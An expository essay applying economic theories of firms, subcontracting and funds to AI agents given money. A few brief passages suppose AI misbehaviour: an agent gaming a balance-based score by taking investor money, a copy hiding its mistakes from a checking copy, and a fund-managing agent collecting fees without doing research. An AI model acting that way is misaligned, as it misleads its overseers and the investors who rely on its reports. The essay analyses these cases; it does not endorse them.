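# Would AI agents with money form firms, hire subcontractors and raise investment funds?

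## The question and what would count as an answer

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as buying goods, writing to people or running code. Developers now give some of these systems money to spend, or tell them to earn it. People who want to make money have long set up companies with staff, contracted with outside suppliers and created funds to invest other people's savings. Whether AI agents would do the same is partly a question for economics, which has theories of why each of these arrangements exists. It also depends on how the agents work and what their designers have given them.

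Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a convenient version of the task in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023). An AI would get $100,000 and the instruction "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months". It would need to design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics hubs, negotiate contracts and run marketing campaigns. A human would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the papers. The proposal tests what an AI can get done, whereas Alan Turing's 1950 test checks whether human judges can tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In January 2026 Suleyman restated the test with the condition that the agent make the money "legally", as Agarwal (2026) reported in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*.

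The instruction leaves the agent almost entirely free to choose how to organise the work. It could do everything itself that a computer can do, start further AI processes and split the work among them, or pay a freelance designer. With a human's signature it could register a company, and it could try to persuade investors to add to the $100,000. It can hardly avoid dealing with some outsiders, since an AI without a factory has to buy its products from somebody who has one. The instruction doesn't require any of the other arrangements. Suleyman pictured a successful system "plugged into a company or organization", which differs from founding one.

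### The forms and the costs behind them

Delegation means handing a task, with some freedom over how to do it, to another agent or person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, add that the delegating party also passes on authority and responsibility, which makes delegation more than splitting up a job. They list four options for an AI agent with a task: do it alone, give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, give it to another agent it has come to trust, or try an agent it has never worked with. Each option has its own expected cost and level of confidence.

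A subagent is another AI process that an agent starts and directs, often a copy of the same model. Subcontracting is narrower than delegation because the other party must be independent and do the work for a price. An agent that starts ten copies of itself to answer customers' emails has delegated the work without subcontracting it.

In economics, a firm is a lasting arrangement in which members work under an authority that directs them and hold assets in common, so that nobody has to buy each task on a market. In law, a registered company that consists of one agent and a bank account is also a firm, though it has hardly any internal organisation. Twenty subagents that work for months under one coordinating agent, from one budget, look much like a firm in the economic sense even if nobody has registered them. A fund pools several owners' money under one manager, who invests it and is paid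 from it.

The arguments for these forms rest on a few economic ideas, which a small business can illustrate. Suppose the agent sells desk lamps. The mould is a fixed cost, because it costs $20,000 however many lamps it makes. Each further lamp costs $12 to produce, which is the marginal cost. The average cost of *n* lamps is 20,000/*n* + 12 dollars, or $212 each for a hundred lamps and $14 each for ten thousand. The same arithmetic applies to investing. A market-data subscription at $50,000 a year would cost half of a $100,000 portfolio but only half of one per cent of a $10 million one, so a manager with such costs has a reason to manage other people's money as well as its own.

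Outside capital is money supplied by someone other than the party that decides how to use it. The $100,000 in Suleyman's test is outside capital, because a human provides it and the agent spends it. It is not a fund, because it has a single owner and the agent takes no fee.

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking the work and enforcing the deal. If a photographer charges $200 for pictures of the lamp, and searching, haggling and checking use another $60 of the agent's computing budget, the pictures cost $260. An agent that can make equally good pictures itself for $230 should do so, even though the photographer's price is lower. Ronald Coase's 1937 explanation of why firms exist starts from these costs. They vary a great deal with the task. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a computer can check some results automatically, such as a mathematical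 proof, while open-ended research requires either a trusted partner or expensive oversight.

In economics, a principal is a party that delegates, and an agent is the party that acts for it, whether human, company or AI. The principal-agent problem arises when the two want different things. If the lamp business pays an advertising agency a percentage of what the agency spends on advertisements, the agency has a reason to spend too much. Moral hazard is the temptation to act against a partner's interest when the partner cannot fully observe the other's actions. For example, a photographer paid by the hour may work slowly. Greif and Kingston (2011), in *Institutions*, give the standard example within a firm, in which a worker decides how hard to work and the manager's side bears part of the result.

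In this problem, an AI agent is the principal when it hires and the agent when it works for the human who put up the money. Tomašev and colleagues note that trouble can arise in the second case without any hidden motive, because the designers specified the goal badly. Suppose the designers score Suleyman's test by the agent's account balance. An agent that takes $900,000 from investors on the first morning reaches $1 million before it sells any lamps. The scoring explains why it took on outside capital, whether or not a fund is a good way to invest.

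### Five ways a form can come about

A firm that turns up among AI agents could have got there by at least five routes, which are evidence for quite different things.

One is calculation, in which a single agent works out that the form is profitable. Greif and Kingston describe the human equivalent as rational design, in which founders who correctly understand the effects of different structures choose an efficient one. The lamp-selling agent might count 300 customer emails a day, compare the cost of a standing team of subagents with that of an outside call centre, and set up the cheaper one. An agent that does this is behaving as an optimiser, meaning anything that picks the available action that best serves a given goal.

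What an optimiser would do depends heavily on its goal, however, and "make money" is too vague to determine what it would do. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) argued that maximising profit is no guide to action when the future is uncertain, because each action has a range of possible outcomes and the ranges overlap. Someone has to decide which range is preferable. For example, one plan might be certain to turn $100,000 into $300,000, while another has a one-in-five chance of producing $1 million and otherwise leaves nothing. An agent that cares about its average result would take the safe plan, because the gamble is worth only $200,000 on average. An agent that cares only about passing Suleyman's test would take the gamble. Nobody can determine the goal of today's systems by inspecting them, either. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield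 and Koh (2025) quote Suleyman's instruction as an example of the general orders such agents will receive. They accept that AI agents are optimisers, but add that "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing".

Forms can also arise as an equilibrium among many agents, in which each does best by continuing to act as it does, given what it expects of the others. Greif and Kingston use the example of driving. Americans drive on the right because they expect everyone else to and want to avoid a crash. A law that sent men down the right and women down the left would fail, however clearly it was written, because nobody would have an interest in following it. A fund is somewhat similar. Savers hand over money if they expect to get it back with a gain, and the manager has a reason to pay them if future savers will look at the record. One clever agent cannot create a fund alone, because the fund depends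 on what the others expect and do.

Equilibrium reasoning can show which arrangements could last, but not which one will appear. For example, knowing that all drivers are optimisers doesn't tell us whether they will drive on the left or the right, since either works if everyone does it. Economists also disagree about how much to explain in this way. As Shepsle (2016) describes it in *The Rules of the Game*, the economic historian Douglass North took the rules as given from outside and asked how people would behave under them, while another line of work, associated with Schotter and Calvert, treats the rules themselves as part of the equilibrium. For AI agents, North's approach would take contract law and the company register as given, whereas the other would also need to explain why they exist.

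Competition can produce a form of organisation even if nobody chooses it. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If subcontracting saves money, agents that happen to do it might outlast those that don't, because owners stop paying for agents that lose money. Most of the surviving agents would then subcontract, even though none of them had compared the costs.

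A form of organisation has to appear before competition can favour it, and Alchian treated the chance that it is tried separately from the chance that it survives. Survival is also weaker evidence of merit than it looks, because it can come from luck. Alchian used an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the early winner is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing by luck alone. The success of a single AI-run business may be equally weak evidence of how best to organise one.

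Imitation could also lead an AI agent to hire staff, because businesses in its training data do. Most AI agents run on language models, which learn from vast amounts of human text, and Hadfield and Koh note that this text includes economics textbooks and accounts of how people behave in markets. Alchian also gave imitation a large role, but in his account firms copy rivals they can see succeeding, whereas a language model may copy a practice that has never brought it any success.

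A dispute over a much simpler institution shows how hard it is to rule this out. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli paired language models at random from a population, rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list, and reported that whole populations came to share one name without central direction. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised two objections. First, the program cut each agent's list down to the last name that had matched, which tilted later rounds towards agreement. Second, when shown the rules, most of fourteen models identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, so the models in the experiment might have been repeating what their training data said about such games.

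Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models responded as if they were facing a single partner. The models identified sticking with the first name that matched as the best move, but this would have left different pairs stuck on different names. The researchers therefore argue that knowledge of the game cannot explain agreement across the whole group. They reserve "emergent" for results that come from purely local incentives without any central institution.

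The reply seems fairly strong for arbitrary names, since published writing gives no reason for one of two meaningless letters to win. It applies poorly to firms and funds. Business writing often advises growing companies to incorporate, recruit and raise capital, so the training data favour a particular answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues acknowledge that games with a known best strategy or a famous outcome are more exposed to this problem. They report that most models asked about one such game gave answers attributing their choices to the published literature.

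One way to separate imitation from calculation is to change the costs. If an agent keeps recruiting when recruits cost more than they bring in, imitation is the better explanation, while stopping would be some evidence of calculation. An agent can also do both, like a person who learns from a textbook that firms save on transaction costs and then checks whether that holds for their own business.

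Finally, a designer or a law may supply an organization's form. Tomašev and colleagues observe that programmers have largely hard-coded who delegates what to whom in current multi-agent systems. Greif and Kingston call the state the most important source of formal rules, and Hadfield and Koh describe firms as "fictional entities created by corporate law". If a retail platform accepts only registered businesses, an agent that wants to sell there will get a company registered even if it has no other use for one.

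Only calculation and equilibrium bear directly on what optimisation predicts. Calculation concerns the best action for one agent, and equilibrium concerns the best actions of several agents when each depends on the rest. Competition, imitation and supply could each fill an economy with firms whose members had never compared forming a firm with the alternatives. In practice the routes mix. For example, a law that makes incorporation cheap also changes an agent's calculation. The useful question about any particular firm is therefore whether it would still exist if the law, the training text or the designer's instruction were different.

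### Supplied and chosen forms

That question is hard to answer in full, but we can usually answer a rougher one, which is whether the form was supplied or chosen. A supplied form is an institution that a test's designers, rules or instructions put in place. A chosen form is one that agents adopted when they had other options and nobody had named it to them. If the instructions tell an agent it is chief executive of a company with three employees, the firm is supplied, and the agent's skill at running it doesn't show whether it would have founded one. If the agent has only money, an email account and a goal, and after a week it is paying the same two freelancers every day under standing orders, it has chosen something close to a firm.

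Forming firms, hiring subcontractors and raising investment funds have to be judged separately. Gil (2026) reported that the start-up Skyfall AI plans to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it. Skyfall would be supplying the firm, so the AI would not have formed it. Whether the AI then uses subcontractors, and whether it does so unprompted, would be a separate finding.

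An agent's behavior is harder to classify when the designers give it a button for hiring contractors but leave it free to ignore the button. The designers supplied the option, but the agent's use of it is still some evidence, because people ignore many of the rules and options in front of them. Greif and Kingston mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit on highways in Massachusetts, where the police never stop a car for doing 68. An agent that presses the button only when hiring pays has shown that it can judge a form of organization when offered one, but not that it would have thought of it.

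*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between whole economies of AI agents according to their origin. Intentional economies are built deliberately, for instance as a safe place to experiment, while spontaneous ones grow up as the technology spreads. An economy's origin doesn't settle whether the forms in it are supplied or chosen. According to the paper, a spontaneous economy with open borders would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. That economy already has companies, contracts and funds, so nearly every form in it could be supplied. An artificial town built for an experiment might contain no firms on the first day, and any that appeared later without prompting would be chosen.

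An organisational form that agents choose themselves is better evidence for the claim about optimisation than one they are given, but not proof, because agents can adopt a form unprompted out of imitation. The evidence is stronger if agents use the form when it saves money and drop it when it does not, and stronger still if agents with different training adopt the same form.

An agent may never found a company because it has no legal means to do so, or only a few months to earn back the setup cost, so the absence of firms doesn't by itself show that agents wouldn't form them. The three forms also have different requirements. Subcontracting pays if someone else can do a single task for less, after transaction costs. A firm has to be worth keeping from one task to the next, and a fund also needs outsiders who are willing to hand over their money.

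## Why firms exist: economic theory from 1937 to 2000

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why most production happens inside firms when economists described prices as able to coordinate everything. Within a firm, people change departments because a manager orders it, not because the other department offers them more money. Cloth production did not strictly need firms, since a weaver in 1930s Lancashire could rent a room and power, and get looms and yarn on credit.

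Economists have since offered several answers. Some assume that people pursue their own interests at their partners' expense. Others assume only that people are slow, have limited knowledge and can't talk to everyone at once. An AI agent could have those limits without being selfish, so only some of the reasons for human firms may apply to AI agents.

### Coase and the cost of using the market

Coase argued that firms exist because using a market has costs, now called transaction costs. An employer avoids many of them by replacing separate contracts for each exchange with a single contract, in which a worker agrees to follow directions within stated limits in return for pay. This is especially useful when the buyer wants a service for a long time but can't predict the details. For example, a lamp business may know that it will need photographs all year but not which lamps it will need photographed.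 Coase thought the relationship could be called a firm once the contract left such decisions to the buyer, though he saw no sharp line between a firm and a market deal.

His rule can be written in symbols, which he did not use himself. Let *M* be the cost of doing a piece of work inside the business, *G* the cost of organising it there, *P* the market price and *T* the transaction cost. The business should do the work itself when

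*M* + *G* < *P* + *T*.

For the lamp photographs, *P* was $200, *T* was $60 and *M* + *G* was $230, so the agent should buy them only if photographers cut their price below $170.

Coase thought that one giant firm doesn't produce everything because each additional activity costs more to organise than the last, and because an overstretched manager makes more mistakes. Suppose the work itself costs the same inside and outside the firm, each market deal costs $60 to arrange, and organising costs $10 for the first activity, $20 for the second and so on. The firm gains by doing the first five activities itself, breaks even on the sixth and buys everything else.

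Coase also considered rival explanations for firms. He wrote that firms would arise if people preferred to work under someone's direction and accepted less pay for it, but he dismissed this explanation because most people seemed to want to be their own master. It may fit AI agents better than it fits people, since developers train them to follow instructions. The economist Frank Knight had argued that firms come from uncertainty, because confident people guarantee wages to cautious ones and in return direct their work. Coase replied that someone with good judgement can sell advice or trade on that judgement instead. An AI agent that forecasts demand well can also do either of these instead of hiring staff.

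Coase accepted that governments can bring firms into being. A sales tax applies to a sale between two companies but not to the same exchange between two departments of one company, so it gives companies a reason to merge even if they have no other. In the terms used earlier, the tax law would have supplied the form. Coase doubted that such rules were the main reason firms exist.

Coase's argument assumes only that searching, bargaining and organising use up resources, not that anyone is lazy or dishonest. These activities use computing time when software does them, so his inequality also applies to AI agents, though the sizes of its four terms may be very different. Lower coordination costs would not necessarily lead agents to form large firms. Coase noted that the telephone lowers the cost of organising people at a distance, but that firms shrink if it lowers the cost of using the market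 even more.

### Shirking in teams

Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a different explanation in 1972. They denied that an employer has any special power to command. An employer can dismiss a worker, but a customer can also "dismiss" a grocer by shopping elsewhere. They argued that the firm is distinguished by team production, where several people produce something together and nobody can tell how much each contributed. If two men lift a heavy crate into a truck, for example, someone who sees only the loaded crate can't tell how hard each man worked. Alchian and Demsetz's remedy was a monitor who watches the team, can replace its members and keeps whatever is left after paying them, which gives the monitor a reason to watch carefully.

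Suppose two partners split their takings equally. Effort costs each partner 6 and adds 10 to joint output. If both work, they produce 20 and each gains 10 − 6 = 4. A partner who stops working saves 6 and loses only 5, half of the missing output. This is true whatever the other partner does, so both shirk and get nothing, although they could have shared a gain of 8.

Dividing the money differently doesn't help. Nobody can see which partner was idle, so to keep both at work, each must lose at least 6 when output falls from 20 to 10. That comes to 12 in all, but output has fallen by only 10. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that this problem is general. Border (2004), a set of notes on the result also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a full proof for any number of members who can vary their effort by degrees. At the efficient level of effort, the burden of the last bit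 of work on a member, measured in money, equals what that work adds to output. To deter every member of a team of *n* from skipping that last bit, total pay would have to fall by about *n* times the lost output. But if the members always share out exactly what they produce, total pay falls only by the lost output.

The solution is to let someone outside the team keep part of the money. Suppose an owner pays each partner 7 if output reaches 20, and nothing otherwise. A partner whose colleague is working now gains 1 by working and nothing by shirking, and the owner keeps 6. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners and workers are partly different people have an advantage over partnerships that divide their whole output. Holmstrom's owner can be useful just by keeping the money the team forfeits when it misses the target, without having to watch the workers as Alchian and Demsetz's owner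 does.

This arrangement is fragile. A partner who expects the other to shirk should shirk too, since one person's effort can't reach the target. The owner also gains if exactly one partner is idle, because it then pays nobody and keeps 10, compared with 6 when both work. It could pay one partner 2 to stay at home and still keep 8. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that Holmstrom's scheme doesn't generally produce the best effort when the members dislike risk. Partners who expect to work together for years can also discipline each other without an owner, and *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) treats repeated dealings and the outside owner as the two simple cures for shirking.

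Both cures address hidden effort, but team members can also have information that the others lack, whether or not they hide it. The 2017 paper's example is professional cycling, where a rider knows more than his team about his own fitness on the day. The sprinter Mark Cavendish complained that his team's managers made its riders work for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong.

For people, the team explanation rests on effort being unpleasant, hard to observe and rewarded through a private share. AI agents don't get tired in the sense the theory needs, but computing costs money. Two agents that each pay for computing from their own account, and care only about that account, are in the same position as the two partners. Each would spend 6 to gain 5, so neither works. If they share one account and care about its balance, each piece of work costs the account 6 and adds 10, so both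 work without an owner or a monitor.

Agents may also be easier to observe. A business can record every step of the agents it runs, although somebody still has to check the records. It usually can't see inside a contractor's system, so it may have to judge contractors by comparing their results. Holmstrom found that such comparisons are useful only for the information they reveal. If ten agents all sell less this month, a fall in demand is a more likely explanation than all ten starting to shirk.

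### Hold-up and ownership

Another group of economists studied deals in which one side has to invest before the other has to pay. Problems arise when the investment is worth much more within the relationship than outside it, and the parties can't write a contract that settles in advance how to divide the gain. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, attribute this idea to Oliver Williamson and to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, who developed it in the late 1970s.

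Suppose a supplier must spend 60 on a tool that makes a part worth 100 to one buyer and nothing to anyone else. The supplier can't recover the 60 once it has spent it, so it would then accept a low price rather than none. It expects to settle near the middle, at 50, and lose 10. Because of this hold-up problem, the supplier never makes the tool, and the two sides miss a gain of 40.

An enforceable promise to pay 70 would solve the hold-up problem, so hold-up matters only where contracts have gaps. A contract might have a gap because nobody can describe the part precisely until the buyer has finished designing its own product. Common ownership can then help, because a buyer that owns the tool spends 60, receives something worth 100 and has nobody to bargain with.

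Grossman and Hart thought this account left out a step. If the buyer takes over the supplier's company, the former owner becomes an employee who is just as self-interested as before, and it isn't obvious why he should be easier to deal with. Their answer is that owning an asset gives the owner what they call residual rights of control, which are the rights to decide everything about the asset that the contract doesn't mention. In their example, a publisher contracts with a printer for a certain number of copies of a book. If the book sells well and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether to do one. A printer who owns the press can refuse, and so gets a larger share of the gain from a second run. Ownership therefore affects how the parties will split later gains, which affects how much each is willing to invest now.

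This explains why mergers can do harm as well as good. Suppose a supplier's manager could make an improvement worth 30 to the buyer, through effort he values at 10. If he owns the plant, he can expect to bargain for half of the 30, so the effort is worthwhile. If the buyer owns the plant and can use the improvement without his consent, he may get nothing and won't bother. The buyer can't fix this by promising to interfere only when it is useful. Residual rights cover the decisions that nobody could specify beforehand, so a contract can't spell out when the owner may use them.

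Grossman and Hart define a firm by the assets it controls, regardless of how it pays the people who work for it. They point out that independent insurance agents own their client lists, while agents who are employees don't. They treat a contractor who uses only the firm's tools and assets like an employee.

By that standard, some apparent subcontracting between AI agents would be internal organisation. Suppose an agent pays another AI process per task, but that process runs on the agent's computing account, uses the agent's customer database and keeps no records of its own. The payments resemble a market transaction, but the agent controls everything of value. A contractor that keeps its own tools, client list and working notes is more independent, and this affects how the two bargain.

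Independence also includes the ability to leave. In *The Firm as a Subeconomy*, Holmstrom (1999) argued that one firm can't regulate all trade because the right to exit is a valuable incentive and a check on the abuse of power. A subagent doesn't have this right if another agent can switch it off at will.

The hold-up explanation applies when the parties bargain for themselves and one makes an investment that is worth less elsewhere. AI agents working for different owners can easily meet both conditions. If an agent spent heavily on adapting its software to one client's records, the client's agent, with orders to keep costs down, would have a strong reason to demand a lower price afterwards. Agents could perhaps write much longer contracts than people do, which would close some gaps, but they couldn't write terms for events that neither side foresees. A good reputation would help too, but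 Grossman and Hart note that reputation helps separate companies as well as merged ones, so it doesn't obviously favour either form.

The problem disappears if the supplier and the buyer are agents that share one account and one purpose, because any price one pays the other stays in that account. The tool costs 60 to make and is worth 100, so the supplying agent makes it.

### Organisation without conflict

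People who all want the same result still need some organisation if they have different information. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner called such a group a team, and they set out team theory in a book in 1972. They used it to work out what each member should observe, what members should tell each other, and how each should act on what they know.

Agents that agree completely about their goal can still lack information they need from each other. Suppose one agent takes lamp orders and another buys the materials. Customers will order either 100 or 300 lamps, with equal probability, and the business loses $1 for every lamp's worth of material too many or too few. Without a report from the first agent, the business loses $100 on average, whatever quantity between 100 and 300 the buyer chooses. A report on the orders would be worth sending if it cost $30 but not if it cost $150.

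Messages also take time to read and combine. *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing* (Radner, 1993) models managers as information processors of limited capacity, and measures an organisation by how many managers it needs and how long it takes to turn information into a decision. More managers can reach a decision sooner, but they do more work in total. Suppose a clerk takes one minute to add one figure to a running total, and a company needs the total of 64 sales figures. One clerk needs 64 minutes. Eight clerks can add eight figures each in eight minutes, then combine their subtotals in pairs in three one-minute rounds. They finish in 11 minutes but do 71 minutes of work between them, because they also have to add the subtotals. Thirty-two clerks finish in seven minutes and do 95 minutes of work. Adding more clerks doesn't make it any faster, because they still have to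 combine the subtotals in pairs.

The result is a hierarchy in which some clerks pass their totals to others, although nobody needs supervising. The clerks don't have to be human. Programs also read reports at a limited speed, and the language models behind most AI agents can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

Delay can also limit how large a single organisation should be. Grossman and Hart found Coase's limit on size unconvincing, because an overstretched owner could always hire another manager. The objection seems even stronger for software, since the other manager could be a copy. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, explain why more managers may not be enough. The firm in their model sets its output centrally, so it must estimate the total demand from many sales offices as conditions change. Each division could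 use a small firm's forecasting methods, but combining the forecasts would take time, so the large firm would be using older information than a small firm does. If it let each division act on its own forecast without coordination, it would in effect be several firms.

Van Zandt and Radner also found two effects that favour large firms. Independent fluctuations in different markets partly cancel out, so a large firm's total demand varies less relative to its size. What a firm learns about one market may also help it to forecast another, so the same information processing can serve both. Whether size is an advantage therefore depends on the assumptions in their model. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, which describes a related model, likewise finds that faster processing by managers allows larger hierarchies, while a faster-changing environment favours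 smaller ones.

AI agents could bring about both changes at once, by thinking faster and by making their competitors' behaviour change faster. Earlier computers may have had a similar effect. Van Zandt and Radner cite 1994 work by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that linked information technology to smaller firms, although faster management might be expected to make firms larger. Van Zandt and Radner suggest that the technology may also have made each firm's environment change faster, but they leave the question open.

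Luis Garicano's model, published in 2000, starts from limits on what people know. Workers meet problems of varying difficulty, solve those they understand and pass the rest to someone more knowledgeable, so that experts don't spend time on work that doesn't need them. In 1924 Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, similarly described his job as dealing with exceptions while others handled the routine. *Transformative AI and Firms*, by Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, describes the research that followed from the model.

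For example, suppose that learning to handle routine problems costs $100 per person and learning to handle rare ones costs another $900. Training ten workers to handle both costs $10,000. Training ten workers to handle only routine problems, plus one expert to handle both, costs $2,000. The company can pay the expert's wage out of the $8,000 it saves, as long as the expert has time to help with all the rare problems. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, a survey of this research by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, reports that the early evidence confirmed many of the approach's main implications.

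Garicano's explanation applies to software less directly than Radner's. Each person has to learn separately, whereas Chatterji and colleagues point out that a machine's know-how is stored in the model's numerical weights and moves easily to other machines. Every copy of an expert model has the same expertise, so limiting what some copies know would save no training costs.

The same kind of hierarchy could still come from running costs. Suppose a small model answers a question for 1 cent and a large one for 50 cents, and one question in ten needs the large model. Sending 1,000 questions straight to the large model costs $500. Trying the small model on all of them and passing on 100 costs $60. This works only if the small model can detect which questions it can't answer. Agents also pick up knowledge on the job that isn't in their weights, such as a customer's history. Other copies can read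 an agent's notes, but that takes time, so it may make sense for one agent to look after each customer.

### Copies and strangers

If every AI agent in a business were a copy of the same model and shared one goal, the agents would have no reason to shirk or to demand better terms once others depended on them. They would still need time to process information and would know different things. The theory therefore predicts that they would divide up the work and assign some copies to coordinate others, perhaps in several layers. They would have no reason under the theory to pay each other wages, appoint an owner to collect forfeited pay, or fight over who controls the customer list.

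Whether such a group is a firm depends on how broadly the word is defined. The copies fit the economic definition, but the information-processing models don't explain why the members belong to one firm. Grossman and Hart make the same criticism of earlier work on hierarchies, saying that it applies equally well to hierarchies of outside contractors. Van Zandt and Radner acknowledge that their own model treats each centralised decision as a firm. For AI agents, it seems safer to say that these theories predict an organisation rather than a firm. If the copies start with one account, common ownership follows almost automatically, because no copy has anything of its own to contribute or withhold.

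Van Zandt and Radner hold that joint decisions can create an enterprise even when ownership stays separate. In their example, two farmers buy a large tractor together and cultivate all their land as one, though each still owns his own fields.

Agents with different owners or goals have all the reasons people have for forming firms. They may skimp on shared work, exploit a partner's investment and conceal what they know, and they also face the costs of search and delay. This is true even if they run on the same model, because identical weights don't guarantee a shared goal. If two retailers rent the same AI system and one sells to the other, copies of a single model will bargain on opposite sides.

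An AI-run business might therefore tend to consist of the agents that share its goal. Coordination among them avoids the costs of mistrust, so *G* in Coase's inequality is low and the business has reason to give work to another copy. It would subcontract where *M* is high because copies can't do the work well, as with manufacturing or photographing a real lamp, or where an outsider is so much cheaper that the saving covers the transaction cost. On this reasoning, easy copying favours keeping work inside the business over subcontracting, at least for work that a computer can do.

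All of this assumes that copies can share a goal, and there are good reasons to doubt it. If each copy has its own account, an instruction that mentions "your account" gives each a different goal. Their interests can then conflict, like those of two people who both want to be world chess champion. A designer can avoid this by giving the copies one account and telling them to maximise its balance, but they may still disagree about which gambles to take, as two agents given Suleyman's instruction might.

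Dividing the work can also create conflicts. A coordinating agent might tell one subagent to increase sales and another to cut advertising spending. If each pursues only its own assignment, they will work against each other, much as departments in a human company do. The coordinator could tell both to pursue total profit, but then each would need to know far more about the rest of the business, which would again require more communication.

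Tendencies that come from training are a harder problem, because designers can't remove them just by giving the model instructions. If training had rewarded a model for getting its own work approved, every copy would tend to seek approval. A copy that made a mistake would then have a reason to hide it from the copy checking its work, which is moral hazard between identical agents. Hadfield and Koh's warning that we can't be sure what AI agents are optimising therefore applies inside a group of copies as well as between the group and its owner.

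However, copies might cooperate even with separate accounts, because each could reason that the other, being identical, will make the same choice. In the partnership example, that leaves only two possible outcomes, 4 each if both work and nothing if both shirk, so both should work. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither copy's decision causes the other's. The argument also becomes weaker once the copies have read different documents and received different instructions, as they would in any business that divides its work.

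Copies don't have to value each other's money as much as their own for shirking to disappear, however. Suppose each of the two partners values a dollar for the other at a fraction *w* of a dollar for itself. Working costs the worker 6 and brings each partner 5, so it is worthwhile when 5 + 5*w* > 6, or when *w* is above 0.2. The threshold happens to be the same in the hold-up example, where the supplier loses 10 by investing and the buyer gains 50.

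Larger teams need much closer agreement. If ten partners share equally, a worker keeps only 1 of the 10 that its effort adds, and the other nine partners split the remaining 9. Working is worthwhile only if *w* is above about 0.56. Two copies with slightly different goals might manage without a monitor or an outside owner, but ten copies with the same differences would need one.

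## Why funds exist: fixed costs and outside capital, 1958 to 2004

An AI agent can have too little capital for help to be worth paying for, even when all the help it needs is available. Fixed costs such as research take a larger share of a small investor's money, which gives small investors a reason to want more capital. It is less obvious that this is also a reason to set up a fund, since there are other ways to get capital.

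### The break-even point

Suppose an investing agent pays a fixed cost of *F* a year for data and computing. It has capital *K* and earns an excess return *a*, which is the return above what the same money would earn in an index fund. An index fund simply holds every share in a market, so it needs almost no research. Compared with leaving its money there, the agent makes a yearly profit of

*aK* − *F*,

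and it breaks even when *K* = *F*/*a*.

If *F* is $5,000 and *a* is 10%, an agent with $10,000 gains $1,000 from its research but pays $5,000 for it, losing $4,000. It would need $50,000 to break even, which would take about 33 years to reach in an index fund that grew by 5% a year.

Outside money can close the gap much sooner. Suppose outsiders let the agent invest their money and pay it 20% of the excess return. Each outside dollar earns the agent 2 cents a year, so $200,000 brings in the missing $4,000, and the outsiders keep the other $16,000 of excess return. Every further $100,000 would add $2,000 to the agent's profit.

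All of this relies on the strong assumption that *a* is above zero. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, note that studies since 1968 have found little evidence that managers of mutual funds, which are open to ordinary savers, beat passive benchmarks such as an index. The evidence on whether language models can beat the market is thin. Public contests such as Alpha Arena test this, but ThinkAdvisor (2026) described such contests as "far from academically rigorous". Language models also differ in what they do with the money. Under the same prompt, one made 158 trades and Alibaba's Qwen made 1,418.

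An agent with no skill can still profit from a fund if outsiders overrate it. Suppose it charges 1.5% a year of the money it manages. The fee on about $333,000 would cover its $5,000 of costs even if it never beat the index, and it could then stop doing research and still collect the fee. An agent optimising for profit might well discover this, so the existence of a fund is poor evidence that its manager invests well.

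### Falling returns to scale

The calculation so far suggests that an agent should accept as much outside money as it can get. Berk and Green assume instead that returns fall as a fund grows, because a manager with more money researches each investment less thoroughly or places larger orders that move prices against it. Suppose the agent's excess return is 0.10 − 0.0000001*K*, so that each extra $100,000 lowers it by one percentage point.

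| Capital | Excess return | Yearly gain before fixed costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 9.9% | $990 |
| $100,000 | 9% | $9,000 |
| $300,000 | 7% | $21,000 |
| $500,000 | 5% | $25,000 |
| $800,000 | 2% | $16,000 |
| $1,000,000 | 0% | $0 |

The gain peaks at $500,000. Beyond that, another dollar earns less than it takes away from the dollars already there.

In Berk and Green's model the manager keeps the whole gain, because skill is scarcer than money. Investors keep adding money to a fund until they expect it only to match the index. If our agent put $490,000 of outsiders' money beside its own $10,000, it could charge them 5% a year and they would do no worse than in an index fund. The agent would collect $24,500 in fees and earn $500 more on its own money than an index fund would pay, for a total of $25,000.

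A manager with no money of its own could earn the same sum by charging 1.5%. The fund would then attract about $1.67 million, of which the manager would invest $500,000 actively and put the rest in an index fund. Berk and Green use this to explain why successful funds come to resemble the index as they grow, without assuming that anyone has deceived the investors.

Outside capital is therefore worth less to a rich agent. An agent with $300,000 gains $21,000 a year on its own, so outsiders can add at most $4,000 a year, and the agent might spend more than that on finding investors and reporting to them. An agent with $500,000 gains nothing from outsiders unless it dislikes risk and wants others to share its losses.

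The Medallion fund fits this prediction. Renaissance Technologies, an American firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, runs Medallion with computer models. It closed the fund to new outside investors in 1993 and bought out the last outsiders in 2005. By then its owners and staff had made enough to supply the capital themselves. Renaissance also pays out profits to stop Medallion from outgrowing its opportunities. In 2005 it opened another fund for outsiders, whose slower trading could absorb far more money. Secrecy and other motives may also have mattered, but a firm that could profitably invest unlimited capital would have had little reason to return any.

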